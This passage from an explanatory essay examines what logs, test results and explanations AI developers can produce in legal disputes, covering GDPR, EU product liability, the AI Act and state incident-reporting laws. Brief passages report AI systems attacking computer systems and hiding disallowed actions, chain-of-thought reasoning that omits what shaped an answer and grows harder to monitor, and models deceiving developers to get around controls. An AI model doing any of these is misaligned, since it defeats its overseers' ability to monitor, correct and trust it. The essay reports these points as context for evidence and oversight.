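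Discovery and explanations under the GDPR also produce different evidence. A GDPR explanation concerns one person. If Mobley had asked for one in Europe, he might have learned which change to his application would have produced a different result, but not whether the software rejected older applicants more often than younger ones with similar qualifications. Discovery can uncover internal tests, employees' emails and data about thousands of applicants, but it may never show Mobley how to improve his next application.

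Drivers in Europe have begun to combine individual access requests into something closer to discovery. A Dutch foundation has brought a collective claim alleging that Uber unlawfully automates drivers' pay and the allocation of rides, according to WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, a summary of the court summons. Drivers obtained their trip records through access requests, and the foundation hired the economics consultancy Oxera to analyze them. Oxera's preliminary estimate is that 48 percent of drivers in the Dutch data came to earn less per hour, losing an average of 7,508 euros a year. In the British data, 66.7 percent lost an average of 5,337 pounds.

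These figures come from one party, and no court has tested them. More than half of the Dutch drivers did not lose income, and drivers who request their records may not be typical. Uber will probably also argue that falling demand or more competition reduced earnings. But the foundation had data on real trips before any judge ordered Uber to produce evidence in the case, whereas Mobley had little more than his rejection emails when he sued.

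## Which records and explanations should AI developers be ready to give?

Uber described its procedure for reviewing account closures, but it lost the cases of three drivers in Amsterdam because it could not show that anyone had followed the procedure for them. Other parties weakened their cases by not producing equally ordinary material, such as an airline's tariff, test results for a budget formula or the question an expert had typed into a chatbot. Courts have mostly asked what an AI system did, what people knew about it and how they had checked it, and a developer can answer those questions from files kept at the time. Courts have seldom needed to know how the system works internally.

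### A record for each question

| Question in court | Record that would answer it | Where it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| What did the system receive and return? | Input, output, time, model version, the operator's instructions, documents retrieved | *Weber*: the expert could not recall what he had asked Copilot |
| Why did a vehicle act or fail to act? | The software's commands, with a reason for each | Key Largo: the car did not indicate why Autopilot aborted |
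| What warnings did the user see? | Wording, position and date of every notice | *Walters*: OpenAI could prove what Riehl had seen |
| What did the developer already know? | Dated complaints, known faults and fixes | *Bates*: the Horizon error log let an expert trace faults to branches |
| What did anyone test? | Error rates by type of case and group of people | *K.W.*: Idaho had no test results to defend its tool |
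| Was a safer design available? | Alternatives considered, and the reasons for rejecting them | *Benavides*: General Motors already restricted its system by road |
| Did a person decide? | Who reviewed the case, what they read, how often reviewers overruled the software | The Uber drivers |
| Where is the data, and is it intact? | Storage locations, copies, deletion dates | Key Largo: Tesla did not find its own file |

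A stored conversation alone does not show where an answer came from. A business that puts a language model on its website usually adds standing instructions that customers never see, and it may let the software look up documents before answering. If Air Canada's chatbot worked that way, a copy of the instructions and the retrieved page could have shown whether the false refund rule came from the model or from something the airline had written. Companies also update models often, so the record should include the exact version as well as the product's name.

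Different companies may hold these records and explanations. Houston's school district could not check its teachers' scores because SAS kept its algorithm secret. A developer that sells to other businesses should specify in its contracts who stores each record, for how long, and who must hand it over if someone sues.

Test results are useful to a court only if the tests resemble the case. OpenAI's benchmark rankings in *Walters* and the out-of-state studies of COMPAS did not meet that condition. Developers can often predict the complaints they will face. The maker of a shopping chatbot, for example, should know how often the chatbot misstates the refund rules, whatever its average score on general questions.

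People also have to be able to find the record. Tesla had the Key Largo recording but could not find it. A company can test for this by picking an old incident at random every few months and asking someone to retrieve the file. It can also store a hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, and use it years later to check that the file has not been altered.

### Replaying an error

Without a log, the parties may try to reproduce the system's mistake. Suppose the brewery has only its manager's word that the supplier's chatbot approved the valve seal. The supplier's engineer asks the chatbot the same question fifty times, gets fifty correct answers and offers them as proof that the manager is wrong.

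Now suppose that the chatbot in fact gives the wrong answer 2 percent of the time. Each attempt misses the error with a probability of 0.98, so fifty independent attempts all miss it with a probability of 0.98^50, or about 36 percent. The engineer had only a 64 percent chance of seeing the error at all. In general, if an error occurs with probability *p*, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*:

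| Attempts | Error rate of 2% | Error rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 0.2% |
| 50 | 64% | 5% |
| 150 | 95% | 14% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95% |

An error rate of 0.1 percent still matters to a business with many customers. If 10,000 people ask about the seal, about ten will get the wrong answer, but the engineer would need about 3,000 attempts to be fairly sure of seeing one. In the Georgia case, Riehl and Walters made one attempt each. Even if an error appeared in three out of four conversations, there would be a one in sixteen chance that both of them would miss it.

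If the engineer sees no errors in 150 attempts, that is good evidence that the error rate is below about 2 percent, which is relevant to whether the supplier took care. It is much weaker evidence about whether the brewery got the wrong answer, because rare errors still occur. If the engineer sees, for example, three errors in 150 attempts, the true rate probably lies between about 0.4 and 5.7 percent. That would make the manager's account more believable, but the log would show whether it is correct.

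The arithmetic also assumes that the engineer is testing the same system, with the same model version, instructions, retrieved documents and earlier messages. ChatGPT produced the accusation against Walters only after Riehl had entered the web link a second time, so a test that entered it once would not have recreated the conversation. A developer can also save the random seed, a number that fixes the software's random choices. This makes an identical answer more likely but does not guarantee one, because the way the company's computers group and round their calculations can change a word.

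### Why did the model give that answer?

Even a complete log may not show why a language model made an error. The model is a neural network, which generates text by calculating with billions of numbers that its developer adjusted in training. An engineer can save those numbers and repeat the calculation, but no single step in it corresponds to a reason. By contrast, the simple formula that scored Petra's loan application had a weight on late payments, and that weight was the reason for part of her result.

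Asking the model is a poor substitute for records. When Steven Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether the cases it had invented were real, it answered that they were. Many newer models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which developers call a chain of thought. This text resembles the log of reasons that courts have lacked, but it may be incomplete. Researchers can test this by adding a hint to a question. If the hint changes the answer and the steps never mention it, the steps have left out part of what produced the answer.

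This gap may be growing. Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also reported that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Developers should still save the chain of thought, since the model wrote it at the time of the error and it may contain something important, but they should not tell a court that it fully explains the model's answer.

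Interpretability researchers try to read the network's internal activity directly. Anthropic's team long aimed to fully understand how these networks work, but over the past year it has turned toward research that can help with safety sooner. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) described a similar change at Google DeepMind.

Both teams are still trying to find causes. Lindsey wrote that the need for forensic investigation is growing because AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. Anthropic already uses tools that translate internal activity into text to support some of its monitoring, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the primary defense.

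An expert could offer such a finding in court, but a judge applying Rule 702 would want to know how often the method is wrong. The other side would also need access to the model's internals to check the finding, which a company is unlikely to give willingly. Until both problems are resolved, courts should treat a confident explanation of why a model wrote a particular sentence roughly as Judge Bloom treated Moore's opinion on beta software.

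### Showing a cause without explaining the network

A developer can produce good evidence of what caused an error by changing one thing at a time. Suppose a supplier's chatbot gave a brewery a wrong answer, and the log shows that it had first retrieved a two-year-old data sheet. An engineer reruns the saved conversation 500 times with the old sheet and 500 times with the current one. The chatbot gives 410 wrong answers with the old sheet and 10 with the current one.

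The error rate was therefore 82 percent with the old sheet and 2 percent with the current one. Out of every 82 wrong answers with the old sheet, at least 80 would not have occurred with the current one, so the old sheet very probably caused the error in the brewery's case. A court deciding what was more likely than not can use this result without an explanation of how the network processed the sheet. A comparison like this meets that standard on its own only if the suspected cause at least doubles the error rate. The ten wrong answers with the current sheet remain unexplained.

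The party running the comparison chooses what to vary, so the supplier might vary only the data sheet, which an outside firm had provided, and leave its own instructions alone. The brewery's expert should therefore be able to run other comparisons on the same saved version.

Developers should also be ready to give a record of each change to the model, its instructions or its documents, with the date and the error rates before and after. The rule that limited the use of Tesla's recall at trial gives some protection in US federal courts to companies that worry a correction will look like an admission of fault.

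People who contest a decision about themselves usually need less than this. The CJEU suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that a counterfactual explanation might be enough. A developer can supply one for almost any system that still runs, even if nobody understands how it works.

### Europe's new product liability rules

Withholding evidence will soon carry greater consequences in the European Union. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 law on defective products and counts software as a product. It applies to products that a company places on the market or puts into service after December 8, 2026, while the 1985 law still covers older products. Member states have until December 9 of that year to write the new rules into their own law.

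Claimants must still prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. But once they have presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence available to it, as far as is necessary and proportionate. If the defendant does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. If the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage.

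A further presumption seems particularly suited to AI systems. If proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, for example because the technology is complex, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the claimant shows that they are "likely". If judges read "likely" as more likely than not, the claimant gains little where that is already the ordinary standard of proof. The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions.

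In the Key Largo case, Judge Bloom needed proof of bad faith before she could impose the harsher penalties on Tesla. Under the directive, a European claimant whom the manufacturer had wrongly told that a recording did not exist could have asked the court to presume a defect without proving bad faith. The court might refuse if the recording turned up before trial, as it did in Florida. The manufacturer also could not reduce the damages it owed a bystander by pointing to a third party's fault, such as that of a driver who reached for his phone. It could try to recover part of the money from others who were liable.

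Software makers have a particular reason to keep version histories, because two defenses against liability need dated evidence. A company can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after it released the product, but not if the defect came from an update under its control or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. It can also argue that the scientific knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, unless a member state has ruled that defense out.

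The directive has a gap for companies that record nothing. A court can order a defendant to disclose only evidence it has, so a company without logs has not failed to disclose them. The claimant would then have to rely on the presumption for complex cases, and the missing logs might help show that proof was excessively difficult.

The rules also cover only these harms to individuals: death, personal injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), property damage and data loss, excluding property and data used only for professional purposes. Injuries from a car crash would clearly qualify, and so might a death that a family blames on a chatbot. Moffatt's overpaid fare, the harm to Walters's reputation and the brewery's beer would not.

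### Logs and explanations under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act will require companies to ensure that high-risk AI systems can automatically log events throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks, notice substantial modifications and monitor use (*Article 12*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments, postponed this duty until December 2, 2027, for systems that are high-risk because of their use, as in hiring or policing, and until August 2, 2028, for those that are high-risk because they are part of certain regulated products. Systems put on the market before the rules apply to them are covered only if their design later changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

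This logging duty would cover few of the disputes in which logs mattered most. A customer-service chatbot is not normally a high-risk system. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that most of the act does not apply to products under a separate group of sector laws, which includes the rules on approving motor vehicles. The duty would cover software that scores loan applicants or helps to manage workers, so it is more relevant to people like OQ and the Uber drivers.

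Article 12 specifies the log's minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. The log must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Such a log at South Wales Police would have recorded each alert and the officer who checked it, but not the people scanned without a match, so the police could not have used it to address the Court of Appeal's concern about bias. For other high-risk systems, the article does not mention the model version, the user's question or the retrieved documents, so a developer could arguably comply and still be unable to reconstruct an answer.

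According to a copy of Article 19 of the AI Act published by DATUREX, a German data-protection firm, providers must keep the logs for a suitable period of at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Under the product liability directive, an injured person has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. A developer that deletes its logs after six months may therefore comply with the AI Act but no longer have them when someone sues.

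The act's right to an explanation starts on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, and the amendments did not postpone it. But the right concerns decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. A court will have to decide whether anyone can use the right before then. The organization that uses the system must explain the decision, and it will often have to get the information from the developer.

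### Incident reports

California and New York have passed laws that require developers of frontier models, the very large models at the leading edge of the field, to report certain incidents to the state. California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

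New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and uses several of the same definitions, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It has the same 24-hour rule but otherwise allows only 72 hours. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the period begins when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so a company cannot gain time by delaying its conclusion.

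These reports would have been of little help in the decided cases. California counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds
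- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's deception of its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

A false refund rule or an invented lawsuit falls far below these thresholds. A user's death after months of conversations with a chatbot would probably not meet them either, unless a court interpreted "loss of control" very broadly.

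Both states also exempt the reports from their public-records laws. This exemption covers requests made to the government and does not expressly bar a court from ordering a developer to produce its own copy in a lawsuit. A report could then show when the developer knew of a danger, which is the kind of evidence the Key Largo claimants sought from earlier Autopilot crashes.

The AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly, to include serious harm to a person's health or to property and breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) noted that the European Commission had consulted in September 2025 on draft guidance for reporting such incidents but had not yet published the final version.

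### Is it safer to keep less?

Developers have several reasons not to keep all of this, but cost is the weakest of them for text. A million conversations of 5,000 words each would take up about 30 gigabytes, less than many phones hold. Video from cars takes far more space, and so does each retired version of a large model, which also needs suitable computers to run on. A company can limit the expense by keeping full records for a short time and preserving them for longer once someone reports a complaint or crash. Tesla's cars, for example, sent a detailed file only after a crash.

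Privacy is a more serious objection. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, and the news publishers' suit against OpenAI showed that a court may order a company to hand those conversations over. Developers can reduce the conflict between privacy and keeping evidence by deleting routine conversations on a fixed schedule and letting users download their own. But any fixed schedule leaves some claimants without evidence because they had not saved a copy and noticed the harm only after the deletion date.

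Trade secrets are a better reason to limit who sees a record than to have no record. The EU directive lets courts act to keep disclosed secrets confidential, and in CK's case the CJEU called for an authority or court to examine them first. The California and New York laws let developers redact secrets from the safety documents they publish but require them to keep the full text for five years. New York's version of the rule is in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* (2026).

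Company lawyers may worry most that opponents will use a candid record as evidence against the company, and this does happen. The Riverside claimants built much of their case on Tesla's 2017 analysis of steering errors, and the Horizon error log helped defeat the Post Office's defense. Yet Tesla won in Riverside, perhaps partly because careful engineers also try to foresee faults. Idaho stopped its tests on legal advice, but this did not help the state.

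Companies have not always lost much by failing to provide records or explanations, however. Air Canada's defeat cost it far less than a proper logging system would have, and Wisconsin's courts kept using Northpointe's product although the company kept its formula secret. In Riverside, the fire that destroyed the car's data hurt the claimants, because they had to prove that Autopilot was steering. A missing record mainly hurts the side that needs it to prove something. In American cases against private companies, that is usually the claimant, so a developer there can still gain from having few records to hand over. This changes when the developer sells to a public body that must justify its decisions, as Houston had to, or sells a product in Europe under the new presumptions.
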